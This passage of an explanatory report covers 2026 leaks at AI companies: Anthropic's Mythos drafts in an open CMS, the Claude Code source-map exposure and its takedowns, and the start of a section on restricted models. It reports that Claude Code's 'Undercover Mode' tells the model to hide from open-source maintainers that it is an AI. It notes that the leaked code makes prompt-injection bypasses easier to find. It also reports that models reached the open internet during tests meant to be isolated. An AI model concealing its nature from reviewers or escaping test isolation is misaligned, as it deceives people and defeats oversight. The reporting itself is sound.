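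Outsiders could test whether OpenAI chose the accounts for publicity by checking whether people with large followings were over-represented among those who saw the menu. This would be hard to measure because those people's screenshots also spread most widely, so a researcher would need to find users who saw the menu and didn't post about it. Another test is to count slips involving models that OpenAI later delayed or never released. A faulty list would expose whatever was on the server, whereas a publicity team would want to tease products that are about to go on sale.

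No such evidence is public for either case. An accident is the better explanation for o1, because OpenAI has admitted to one. It is also the more likely explanation for Codex, although OpenAI has made no such admission there.

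## Claude Mythos: draft announcements left readable on a public server

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left drafts announcing an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, on a server that anyone could query. The drafts described what the model could do, why the company was worried about it, and who would get it first, whereas OpenAI's slips had revealed model names or briefly let people try a model. The drafts were among close to 3,000 unpublished items that outsiders could reach, according to a count by Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026).

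The server held material for Anthropic's website. Nobody could use the server to download Mythos's weights or send the model a prompt.

Most of the timeline comes from Nolan's reports for Fortune. The rest comes from iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, in which a blogger worked out the technical details from outside the company to find out whether the leak was real.

| Date (2026) | Event |
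|---|---|
| 13 March | Someone creates the draft and edits it for the last time |
| 26 March | Fortune warns Anthropic, which makes a first repair |
| 26 March, 10:25 pm Eastern time | Fortune publishes its first story |
| 26 March, 10 pm in an unstated time zone | The blogger tells Anthropic that the deleted draft is still readable, and gets a reply nine minutes later |
| By the blogger's next morning | Anthropic has switched off all access without a login |
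| 7 April | Anthropic officially announces Claude Mythos Preview |

### An entry that no page displays

A content management system (CMS) is the database and tools a company uses to draft and publish its web pages. Anthropic's CMS appears to be a commercial product called Sanity, which iter.ca identified from image addresses on the company's website. Sanity stores text and pictures, and the customer turns them into pages. When someone opens a page on Anthropic's site, the company's web server presumably fetches the text from Sanity and puts it into a template. If no template uses an entry, it never appears on the site and no link leads to it.

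But the website isn't the only way to read the database. By default, Sanity also lets anyone request published entries directly, without a login, so that a customer's web pages can load their text in the reader's browser. Suppose a company has three entries in such a database:

| Entry | Visible on the website | Readable by direct query without a login | Readable by logged-in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
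| "aprilUpdate", published and shown on the news page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "newModel", published, but no page uses it | No | Yes | Yes |
| "drafts.hiringPlan", an ordinary draft | No | No | Yes |

Leaving "newModel" off the website protects it no better than leaving fern-3 off the menu protected that model, but an employee who checks the site will think it is as well hidden as the hiring plan. The protection is weaker in one respect, because the fern-3 customer had to know the model's name, while someone querying an open CMS can ask for a list of its contents.

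Anthropic had no evident need for this open access. According to iter.ca, Anthropic's own server fetches the site's content from the CMS, so a reader's browser never contacts the CMS. That server could have used a login, and Anthropic could have closed the database to everyone else from the start.

Finding such material takes less patience than it used to. Nolan points out that coding assistants can now write scripts that search an open data store and pick out interesting file names. The blogger at iter.ca asked Claude to try some requests, and it fetched the content behind Anthropic's website.

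### Two accounts of the cause

The cybersecurity professionals Fortune consulted blamed the way the CMS handled uploads. Every file staff added to the central store was public unless someone marked it private, and most files automatically got a public web address. Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to restrict some files.

According to the blogger at iter.ca, someone published the Mythos entry in the database before anyone had built a web page to display it. The blogger guesses that an outsider who was watching the database, perhaps through a service that streams every change, then noticed the new entry. Nolan reports only that Pauwels and Roy Paz, the LayerX Security researcher who later reviewed the Claude Code leak, found the material separately.

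The accounts agree that nobody had to log in or bypass any protection, that the vendor's default setting was open, and that Anthropic's public pages gave no sign of a problem. They differ on what staff did wrong. According to Fortune, staff failed to mark individual items as private, while according to iter.ca, they published an entry too early in a publicly readable database.

For the announcement itself, the vendor's documentation supports iter.ca. Sanity's *Drafts and versions* explains that the system does not return drafts to anyone who hasn't logged in, so an outsider's query would not have found the post if it had been an ordinary Sanity draft. Sanity also gives every draft an ID that begins with "drafts." and treats any ID containing a dot as private. A copy of the leaked post that circulated online includes a query for an entry called "featureMythos", which has neither the prefix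 nor a dot. So the post was probably stored as a published document while its writers still considered it a draft.

Publishing an entry in Sanity updates its "last edited" time, so the announcement, last edited on 13 March, must have been published by then. If the database was already open, anyone could have read the announcement for about 13 days before Fortune's warning.

Fortune's explanation fits the images, PDFs and audio files better, because staff upload these as files instead of writing them as entries. Both explanations could therefore be right about different parts of the collection.

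Neither explains why someone would publish a secret announcement. They may have believed, reasonably, that nobody could see it until a page used it. Sanity also has a mode called Live Edit, which makes no drafts and saves every change straight to the published version, so an employee could publish an entry just by typing in it. There is no evidence about which of these happened.

Anthropic confirmed less detail than either account gave. A spokesperson told Fortune that "an issue with one of our external CMS tools" had made draft content accessible, and attributed it to "human error in the CMS configuration". That could describe either a forgotten privacy setting on a file or a publicly accessible database, though "configuration" fits the database slightly better. The company did not name the product or the setting. It said the problem was unrelated to Claude or its other AI tools, a relevant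 detail because Anthropic has touted automating much of its own software work.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a fuller explanation since. On 1 April its chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, blamed "process errors" and a very fast release cycle for a different leak, the accidental publication of Claude Code's source code the day before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. In October 2026 the company filed for a stock-market listing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions hackers, states and disloyal or pressured employees as threats to the company's data, but doesn't mention the CMS error. It is still not public how many outsiders queried the database, when they started, or how long the older files had been open.

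### The draft that survived deletion

Nolan reported that Anthropic's first repair stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents. The repair was incomplete because Sanity keeps old versions of its customers' documents. When the blogger at iter.ca requested the Mythos entry, the request failed because the entry no longer existed, but adding a past time or a revision number to the request returned the whole announcement.

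This is how the product normally works. According to Sanity's *Data retention policy*, the company keeps a history of every change, including changes to deleted documents. Sanity's *History experience* puts the standard limit at 3 days for free accounts, 90 days for the middle plan and 365 days for large companies. Sanity's *History* states that anyone who can read a document's current version can also read all its earlier ones. Strangers could therefore read every past revision of every post in Anthropic's CMS, including any wording Anthropic had since changed or removed.

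Anthropic then required a login for all access to the database. It could instead have permanently erased the one draft with Sanity's separate "purge" command, which removes a document and its history. Requiring a login was better because it also protected the rest of the database. Even then, copies of deleted images and PDFs may remain for a while in the public caches that speed up delivery of web files.

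Sanity may have tightened its rules later. In January 2026, its documentation required a login only for reading the history of private databases. By September, Sanity's *History API reference* required one for all history requests. Sanity gives no reason for the difference, which may be unrelated to Anthropic.

After the first repair, an employee who repeated the original request would have received an error and could fairly have concluded that the draft was gone. To find the remaining hole, the employee needed to try the other routes to the text from a computer that wasn't logged in. For this CMS, that means requesting the entry by name, requesting its last version before deletion, watching the stream of changes, and opening the direct address of each exposed file. All four should fail. These checks take perhaps half an hour for someone who knows the product, and a little longer for someone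 who first has to find out that the CMS keeps old versions.

The order of the company's response also matters. Deleting the draft removed one item but left the database open, much as correcting one access list at OpenAI would have protected o1 but not necessarily the next model. If a company closes the database first, it can look for any remaining material without hurrying.

Anthropic had good reason to hurry, because news of a leak sends people looking for the leaked material. The blogger began investigating only after seeing the leak, to establish whether it was genuine, and someone with worse intentions could have made the same request that night. An incomplete repair was therefore risky in the hours after the first story, but Anthropic replied within nine minutes, late in the evening, so the repair was incomplete only briefly.

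### What the drafts disclosed

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the announcement existed in two versions that differed only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Someone had changed the title and body of the Capybara version but not the subtitle, which still announced Claude Mythos. In both versions, Anthropic said it chose the name because it evoked "the deep connective tissue" linking knowledge and ideas. Anthropic was presumably still deciding between the two names.

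Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, which it called "by far the most powerful" it had developed. It said the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. News reports on the drafts quote no scores, so competitors learned that Anthropic expected a large improvement but not how large.

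The passages on cybersecurity drew the most attention. Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted that other models would follow that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, because of this risk, the company planned to give organizations early access so they could strengthen their code first. According to The Decoder, API access would then expand gradually. The model was also very expensive to run, and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

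Most of the other items were unused images, banners and logos from old blog posts, so the figure of 3,000 makes the exposure sound larger than it was. A few were more private. One file's title referred to an employee's parental leave. A PDF described a two-day retreat for the heads of large European companies at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside, where guests would try unreleased Claude features. It said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would attend, but didn't name the guests.

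The spokesperson called the materials "early drafts" of texts that Anthropic might publish, and said the exposure had not touched the company's main infrastructure, its AI systems, its security design or any customer data. Neither Fortune nor iter.ca reported anything that contradicts the second statement. A website's CMS is normally separate from the systems that train and run models, so an error in the CMS doesn't expose those systems.

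"Early drafts" is also accurate, given the two names, but it makes the text sound less reliable than it proved to be. The announcement already had headings and a publication date, and Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model with a small group of customers and considered it "a step change". Twelve days later, Anthropic essentially followed the plan in the drafts by launching Project Glasswing, its defensive partner programme, with companies such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and extending access to roughly 40 more organizations.

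The drafts presented cost as an obstacle to general release, but this part of the plan changed. In April, Anthropic announced that it had decided against general release on safety grounds. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company would release models of that class widely only with new safeguards. Anyone who had relied on the leaked plan would have expected the public to get the model eventually, once it was cheaper.

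### Competitors and attackers

Anthropic's rivals learned about a new, more expensive class of model twelve days before the official announcement, or up to 25 days if any of them had found the open database by 13 March. That is enough time to move a launch date, prepare a reply or change a sales pitch, but not to train a competing model, which takes months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was already preparing a large model codenamed Spud, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to time their releases around planned stock-market listings. There is no evidence that OpenAI or anyone else changed plans because of the drafts.

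Anthropic had to answer questions about a dangerous model on a journalist's schedule, before it could name the partners who would help contain the danger. For those twelve days the public knew that the company considered Mythos a serious cyber risk, but not the details of how it proposed to respond. The retreat apparently went ahead. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, wrote that Amodei was due to meet 50 heads of European companies at a mansion in Oxfordshire in May, probably for the same event.

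The drafts gave attackers little they could use directly. None of the reports mentions a working exploit, an undisclosed software flaw or a way to access the model among their contents. Attackers did learn that the model existed, that Anthropic thought it unusually good at hacking, and that some customers already had it, which might have encouraged someone to target those customers. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April that outsiders had accessed Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had announced the model two weeks earlier, so the outsiders may not have learned of it from the leak.

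Defenders got the same early warning and couldn't do much with it either. A security team could install overdue updates sooner, but it couldn't use Mythos to look for flaws until Anthropic gave it access. According to an Axios report that Nolan cites, Anthropic had already privately warned senior government officials about the model, so the organizations that most needed to know may have heard before the leak.

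Nolan thought the Claude Code exposure, which came five days later, was potentially more damaging to Anthropic. That seems right, since competitors mostly learned from the drafts what the company was about to announce anyway.

### The fall in security shares

The clearest measurable effect was on other companies' share prices. On Friday 27 March, the day after Fortune's story, shares in seven cybersecurity firms, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta, fell 5% to 11%, Nolan reported. Bloomberg attributed the drop to the Fortune report, according to PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*. Investors apparently worried that customers would need fewer security products if AI models could do the work.

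The leak probably wasn't the only cause of the March fall in cybersecurity stocks. Investors already had the same worry in February, when Anthropic launched its Claude Code Security tool, and XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) discusses that tool at length in explaining the March fall. A single day's prices don't show how much of the fall came from the news in the drafts and how much from existing worries.

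The fall was also brief, at least for the sector as a whole. TradingPedia's *UBS Flags Cybersecurity Pullback as Entry Point Despite AI Attack Fears* (2026) reported that a fund holding shares in many security companies lost about 4% on the news and recovered by the following week. The bank UBS argued that AI would make attacks faster and more frequent, which would increase demand for protection. Events soon supported this view. Anthropic invited CrowdStrike and other companies into Project Glasswing in April, and by June the announcement of Mythos had increased demand for security software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026).

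The fall was temporary, but anyone who sold that Friday still took a loss. A trader who had found the open database on, say, 20 March could have read the announcement, bet against shares in security companies and profited when the news came out. No one has reported such a trade.

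## Claude Code: source code published inside a software package

On 31 March 2026, five days after the first report on the Mythos drafts, a researcher announced that anyone could read the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code runs on customers' own computers, so Anthropic publishes it as a package for them to install. Anthropic normally compresses the code into a form that people find hard to read, but this package also contained a debugging file from which anyone could recover the original.

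### How a source map restores the original code

Programmers choose meaningful names, leave comments for each other and split a large program into many files. Claude Code's engineers work in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with added notes on what kind of value each variable holds. Here is an invented file called src/price.ts:

```
// Staff pay half price until the March launch.
function finalPrice(price: number, isStaff: boolean) {
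  return isStaff ? price / 2 : price;
}
```

The computer needs neither the comment nor the notes, and it doesn't care about the names. Before a release, a tool called a bundler joins the program's files into one. It can also minify the result, which means removing whatever the computer can do without. The function becomes:

```
function a(n,r){return r?n/2:n}
```

This does the same calculation, but a reader can no longer tell that it is about staff, prices or a launch in March. The engineers have the same difficulty when the program crashes, because the error report refers to function "a" on line 1. To help them, the bundler can also write a source map:

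```
{
  "version": 3,
  "sources": ["src/price.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Staff pay half price until the March launch.\nfunction finalPrice(price: number, isStaff: boolean) {\n  return isStaff ? price / 2 : price;\n}\n"],
  "names": ["finalPrice", "price", "isStaff"],
  "mappings": "AACA,SAASA,EAAWC,EAAeC,GACjC,OAAOA,EAAUD,IAAYA"
}
```

Each group of letters in "mappings" links a position in the compressed code to a position in the original. The letters stand for numbers, with A for 0, C for 1 and S for 9. For the second group, SAASA, a debugger moves nine characters along the compressed line, stays on the same line of the same original file, moves nine characters along that line, and uses the first entry in "names". It can then match "a" in the compressed code to "finalPrice" in the original.

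Someone who only wants the code can ignore the mappings. The "sources" field gives the name of the original file, and "sourcesContent" gives its full text, including the comment about the launch, with \n marking the line breaks. In a real map, both fields list hundreds or thousands of files, and a short script can rebuild the project by writing each text to a file with the right name. The "sourcesContent" field is optional, but without it a debugger has to find the original files elsewhere.

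### How npm chooses the files

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer publishes a package, npm bundles and uploads nearly everything in the project's folder unless the developer lists files to exclude in .npmignore or files to include in the "files" field of package.json.

Suppose the folder contains three items:

```
cli.js        the compressed program
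cli.js.map    its source map
src/          the original code
```

A developer who wants to keep the original code private might write "src/" in .npmignore. npm would then leave out the src folder but include the map, which contains the text of every src file used to build the program. If the "files" field lists only cli.js, npm leaves out the map. But many projects have the bundler put its output in a folder called dist and list that whole folder, so npm packs the program and the map together.

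npm doesn't treat a map as a mistake, because plenty of open-source packages include one on purpose. A developer can see the list of files before publishing by running "npm pack --dry-run", as InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* points out. Companies also have a good reason to make source maps for private programs, since they can keep the maps to themselves and use them to decode customers' crash reports.

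### The first exposure, in February 2025

Anthropic had already exposed Claude Code's source in the month it launched the tool. The code showed how the program worked and how it connected to the company's internal systems, Nolan reported. According to Noqta, a less reliable source, the versions with full source maps were 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, and copies remained on npm mirrors, servers that duplicate the registry, after Anthropic withdrew them.

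Copies of the code, or something very like it, reached GitHub. In a notice that GitHub (2025) published in its archive for 10 March, Anthropic asked the site to remove a repository called dnakov/claude-code and listed many of its forks, which are copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original. Anthropic said it had reviewed a representative number of the forks and believed all or most infringed its copyright. When a network has more than a hundred repositories, GitHub's practice is to accept such a statement and act against the whole network, so it disabled all 438 repositories. A second notice with the same date led GitHub to disable another 15.

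Neither fact proves that the code came from the exposed map, which the first notice doesn't mention. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic sent a takedown notice after outsiders reverse-engineered the tool. That may be the same episode, since people also use "reverse engineering" loosely for extracting files from a map.

Axios called the 2026 exposure the second in just over a year, while InfoQ reported that it was the third error of its kind. Noqta's version numbers may explain the difference. If two releases in early 2025 contained source maps, version 2.1.88 was the third such release but the second incident. "Second" seems the better description, because Anthropic apparently discovered and dealt with the first two releases together.

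### Version 2.1.88

The map in version 2.1.88 was a 59.8-megabyte file, according to AkitaOnRails (2026), a programmer's blog. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that users could use it to recover nearly 2,000 TypeScript files containing more than 512,000 lines of code. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, was the first to point this out publicly. He posted a link on X to an archive of the files, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026). Claw Times reported that the post had more than 28.8 million views.

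Reports disagree about when Anthropic published the package. Ars Technica wrote that it happened early on 31 March, but *Inside Claude Code* gives 30 March. Time zones could explain the difference. CloudInsight's *Claude Code Source Leak Explained* puts the release at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, which was still the afternoon of 30 March at Anthropic's headquarters in California. It puts Shou's post at about 08:23 UTC, which would mean the map was public for about eight hours before anyone announced it.

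CloudInsight's time of 00:21 for Anthropic's release may be a mix-up, because InfoQ gives the same minute for the start of an unrelated attack on another npm package that night. The date is probably 30 March in California and 31 March in Europe, but how long the code was exposed before Shou's post is uncertain.

A more important disagreement is about where the code was. Axios and InfoQ reported that the map only pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. WhyOps says the map itself contained the complete files, in its "sourcesContent" field. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* says the code was in the map and a second copy was in the archive. If the archive was Anthropic's, the company made two mistakes, and withdrawing the npm package would have fixed only one.

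The source map probably contained the code itself rather than a link to a zip archive. At 59.8 megabytes, the file had room for about 117 characters per line across 512,000 lines. That is several times the length of an ordinary line of code, so the full text would easily fit alongside the mappings. The source map format can list the addresses of individual source files but has no field for a zip archive. *Inside Claude Code* also describes Shou decoding the map and then publishing the result.

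Shou's post linked to the archive, so it existed. Reporters may have wrongly assumed that Anthropic owned it, when Shou or someone else may have uploaded the recovered files. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* is careful not to name the owner of the Cloudflare storage bucket it mentions. Anthropic could settle the question by saying whether it owned the bucket, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

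Reports differ on the number of copies. *Inside Claude Code* gives more than 40,000 forks, and WeAreDevelopers, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives more than 41,000. Claw Times, citing The Hacker News, gives 82,000 for a single repository. The figures differ partly because people kept making forks. Some must also refer to different repositories, because one of the best-known copies had a network of only about 8,100 repositories when GitHub disabled it.

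These figures show that within days there were far too many copies for Anthropic to remove. They don't measure how many people studied the code, because forking a repository takes a click or two and many people do it to bookmark something they expect to disappear.

### Who or what caused it

Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error". Its spokesperson said the company was introducing measures to prevent a repeat, but did not explain what the error was.

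Roy Paz, who reviewed the code for Fortune, thought someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal release safeguards. He also said that Anthropic seemed to lack the multiple checks he would expect at a large company. These two criticisms don't fit together well, since a process without checks has little to bypass. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. If that is right, the normal safeguards failed to stop a 60-megabyte map of Anthropic's private code from reaching the public.

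Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave the most specific explanation. In an X post quoted by ITPro, he wrote that there was a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated". Elsewhere he said that the team's release process had several manual steps and that they hadn't done one of them correctly. He didn't say which one, but it could have been deleting the map from the output folder, choosing the right build settings, or reading through the list of files.

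Cherny also said that such mistakes are "never an individual's fault" but the fault of the process, the culture or the infrastructure. His employer's phrase "human error" is slightly at odds with this, but both can be true, since somebody missed a step and the process depended on nobody ever missing it. The WizardLM team at Microsoft had the same problem with its toxicity test. Claude Code's team had less excuse in one respect, because it released new versions frequently and the same kind of file had caused trouble a year earlier.

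Many early reports instead blamed Bun, a tool for running and bundling JavaScript. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun, and Claude Code's engineers use it to build their releases. NodeSource argued that a known defect, number 28001 in Bun's public list, made it generate source maps even with development mode turned off. CloudInsight pointed out that someone had reported the defect on 11 March, 20 days before the exposure.

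The defect was real, but it appears to have been in a different part of Bun. The same day, robobun (2026), an automated account that works on the project, traced it to HTMLBundle.zig, which handles web pages that Bun's built-in server delivers to browsers, and proposed a repair. The repair's test checks whether the server sends source maps only in development mode. Claude Code is a command-line program downloaded from npm, so a fault in serving web pages shouldn't affect it. AkitaOnRails reports that Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, said the defect had nothing to do with Claude Code, and Cherny agreed. Both men had an interest in defending Bun, but the location of the fault supports their account.

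InfoQ and the security company Trend Micro instead blamed Bun's normal settings, writing that Bun makes source maps by default and that Anthropic had failed to exclude them from the package. NodeSource says Bun's documentation promises no maps in production. Even if Bun does make maps by default, that explains only why the map existed, not why Anthropic packed and published it. Trend Micro's more specific claim that the fault was in the .npmignore file is plausible, but outsiders can see only what was in the package, not which setting let the map through.

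Anthropic hasn't explained what it changed after the first exposure, so why its 2025 repairs didn't prevent the second can only be guessed at. The move to Bun between the two exposures may have played a part. If the original repair was a setting in the previous bundler, changing tools would have removed it without anyone deciding to. The repair could also have been an instruction for whoever made the release, which would have lasted only as long as people remembered it.

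### Did AI-written code play a part?

It was natural to suspect that Claude had caused the problem. As of June 2026, Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code by hand for eight months, or since about October 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026). Claude therefore probably wrote a good part of the exposed code, and it may have written the scripts that built the release.

No public evidence shows that something Claude wrote put the source map in the package. Cherny said that people had missed a manual step, and he proposed more automation, including having Claude check releases. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic sells this kind of automation and would rather not blame it. Only Anthropic has the record of who made each change to the release scripts, which would settle the question.

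Fast AI-assisted work may have contributed indirectly. A team that writes code several times faster can release more often, and each release is another chance to miss a manual step. If people get a step wrong once in 500 releases, a team that releases weekly would make the mistake about every ten years, while one that releases daily would make it about every 16 months. This would fit Paul Smith's remark about Anthropic's fast release cycle.

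### What the code contained

InfoQ reported that readers found roughly 40 tools that Claude can use, each with its own permission rules, and a section of about 46,000 lines that manages requests to the model. Other parts let one copy of Claude start and supervise several more working in parallel. NodeSource describes a memory system that always gives the model a short index and fetches longer notes only when it needs them. A background process periodically tidies the notes, and the model has instructions to treat them as hints to check before relying on them.

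Much of the attention went to unreleased features. NodeSource counted 44 feature flags for functions Anthropic had built but not released. KAIROS was an assistant that kept working in the background while the user was away, and ULTRAPLAN let a model on Anthropic's servers work on a difficult plan for up to 30 minutes. BUDDY was a virtual pet with 18 species. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the code included dozens of flags for capabilities that appeared complete but hadn't shipped. Axios also reported that the files revealed internal data on how models performed.

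The code also contained model codenames, which outsiders interpreted differently. InfoQ reported that Capybara referred to a version of Claude 4.6. Paz took it as further evidence of the new model in the drafts that Fortune had seen, and predicted "fast" and "slow" versions of it. Paz's reading seems more likely because Anthropic had used Capybara as another name for Mythos in those drafts. However, engineers sometimes reuse a codename or keep one after plans have changed.

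Some of the discoveries were awkward for the company. Claude Code's "Undercover Mode" instructs the model not to mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers or the company's Slack channels when it contributes to public software projects. Commentators were amused that the company had accidentally published a system for preventing leaks. The instructions also tell the model not to reveal that it is an AI. This is arguably more concerning, because the volunteers who run those projects may want to know whether a person or an AI wrote the code they are reviewing. Another function searched users' messages for swear words to detect frustration.

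Nolan reported that the exposure did not include Claude's weights, and Anthropic said it did not include customer data or credentials. Nobody outside the company can fully verify Anthropic's statement, but so many people examined the files that a working password would probably have become public quickly.

### Takedowns that reached too far

According to WeAreDevelopers, Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 from npm within hours, but people had already copied the code to GitHub. The company then asked GitHub to remove the copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American copyright law. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including nirholas/claude-code and all its forks.

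Some of the repositories contained none of the leaked code. Theo, a developer known online as t3.gg, lost a fork in which he had only edited a "skill", a set of instructions for Claude. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the episode an abuse of the law and said it was illegal to demand the removal of something that doesn't infringe copyright.

The cause was probably GitHub's rule for large networks. Anthropic has a public repository for Claude Code, which the 2025 notice cites as the original work. Many developers fork it to suggest changes, and Theo's fork was apparently one of these. If someone had put the leaked files in another fork of the same repository, that fork and the legitimate ones would belong to one network, and GitHub would remove the whole network after a statement that most of its forks infringed. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort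 unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, confirms that GitHub acted on a claim of this kind.

Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the removals to the 96 forks that its notice listed by address. Roughly 8,000 of the repositories that GitHub had disabled, or nearly 99%, were not on that list, though some may still have contained leaked code. Cherny said the wider effect was unintentional, and his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake". *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) gives 8,100 as the number of notices, but it is the number of repositories.

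Anthropic might have faced a harder argument if anyone had gone to court. American copyright law protects only work with a human author. Someone who received a takedown notice could have pointed to Cherny's remarks about no longer writing code and argued that parts of Claude Code had no protection. Anthropic could have replied that its engineers directed, selected and edited the model's work. The challenger would then have had to show which parts had no human author, which would have been difficult. The question matters more to a company as it writes less of its software by hand.

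### Rewrites and malware

Some developers tried to avoid the copyright problem by rewriting the program. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, published a Python version called claw-code within hours, according to CloudInsight. NodeSource describes it as a rewrite in Rust, so the project may have had versions in both languages.

NodeSource expected developers to defend such projects as "clean-room" work. In clean-room work, one group studies the original program and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the original writes a new program from that description. Copyright covers the way a program is written but not its ideas or functions, so the new program can legally do the same things. A developer who reads leaked code and translates it into Python hasn't done clean-room work, and the original author normally controls translations too. Whether a rewrite infringes depends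 on how closely it follows the original, not just on whether the programming language changed.

Criminals also exploited interest in the leak. Trend Micro investigated malware that attackers disguised as the leaked code, and WatchGuard's *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* warned that attackers often act faster than the developers and researchers who want to see a leak. The trick works well when the real files keep disappearing, because a programmer who finds one repository gone may search for another and download an archive from an account created that morning. Anthropic's takedowns may have made this slightly worse by removing well-known copies that many people had examined, although the company could hardly have been expected to leave its code online for that reason.

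An unrelated attack the same night added to the confusion. Between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC, attackers published infected versions of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests (unrelated to the news outlet). InfoQ warned that people who installed or updated Claude Code during those hours might have received the infected library, because Claude Code depends on it. This could have happened if npm fetched axios separately during installation. If Anthropic's bundler had already copied the library into cli.js, users would have received whatever version Anthropic had when it built the release.

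### How much harm did it do?

Some developers thought the reaction was exaggerated because customers already had the program. Six months earlier, in the September 2025 talk *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, Mario Zechner (2025) had used an ordinary formatting tool to make the compressed file easier to read. He then removed a check that stopped the program from running under a debugger, and changed another so that the command for displaying costs worked for subscribers. A commenter quoted by InfoQ similarly said that anyone could find Claude's instructions as plain text in the program.

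This is a good objection to the more excited headlines, but the map did add something:

| Material | Ordinary package | Package with source map |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Readable | Readable |
| Working logic | Present but compressed | Readable |
| Names of functions and variables | Mostly missing | Present |
| Programmers' comments | Missing | Present |
| Division into files and folders | Missing | Present |
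| Unreleased functions | Missing where the bundler removed them | Present in the files that the map includes |
| Claude's weights | Missing | Missing |

The unreleased functions in the table matter most to competitors. A bundler can remove code that a flag has switched off for the public version, but the source map keeps the original file's full text. According to NodeSource, KAIROS used tools that didn't exist in the public build, so Zechner's method would not have found them. Comments can reveal as much, because engineers use them to record why they chose a design and what went wrong with the previous one.

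Axios judged that the leak would not sink Anthropic but gave its competitors "a free engineering education" and a detailed view of its plans. Competitors had good reason to study Claude Code. ITPro reported that it was by then earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, and that its weekly users had reportedly doubled since 1 January. A rival could save months by learning which approaches Anthropic had tried and kept. But if a large company's engineers read Anthropic's code, the company could find it harder to prove later that they had developed a similar feature independently.

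Evidence that anyone gained much in practice from the exposure is hard to find. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code divides work into set phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and limits which tools its subordinate agents can use. Codex originally let the model decide how to organise the work and relied on the operating system to block dangerous actions. The study found that the two had become more alike. Codex had added a planning mode, defined roles for subordinate agents and an automated reviewer similar to one of Claude Code's permission checks. It had also adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its terms for "hooks", which let users run their own commands at fixed points as the agent works.

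This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had learned from the leak, but much of it has a simpler explanation. Anthropic has to document hooks and plugins publicly so that customers can use them, and anyone using Claude Code can see its planning mode. Companies also copy each other's successful features without needing the source. Similarities in details that only the leaked files revealed would be much better evidence of copying from the leak. The comparison also suggests that the secrets had limited value, since both agents do well on real-world benchmarks despite starting from quite different designs.

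The security risk is hard to measure. Claude Code reads files and web pages that strangers may have written, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, a method called prompt injection. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a defence is easier to get around if you know where the program applies it. Attackers could already read the instructions to the model, but the source map made it much quicker to see how the permission checks worked together. Independent researchers could also use it to find and report the same weaknesses, which might leave customers safer in the end if Anthropic fixed them before attackers used them.

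Two of the exposed defences depended partly on secrecy. Claude Code could add fake tools to its requests to spoil the data of anyone recording its traffic to train a competing model. A competitor who knew this could find and delete the fakes. The program also attached a cryptographic code to each request to prove that it came from Claude Code and not another company's imitation. Anyone with the source could study how the program generated it and try to forge it. Anthropic can change both methods in a new version, but the program has to run on customers' computers, so determined people will always be able to take it apart.

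## Configuration and access failures around restricted models in 2026

Most of the exposures so far involved products that their developers were about to release, but two episodes in 2026 involved models that developers were holding back for safety reasons. In April, a small group used Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission. Between July and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that some of their models had reached the open internet during security tests that should have been isolated from it.

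Ordinary operational errors contributed to both episodes, though neither was strictly a mistaken release. The people who used Mythos Preview knew that they had no right to it, and the faulty tests made it possible for models to get out of the test environment but did not give the public access to them.

### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

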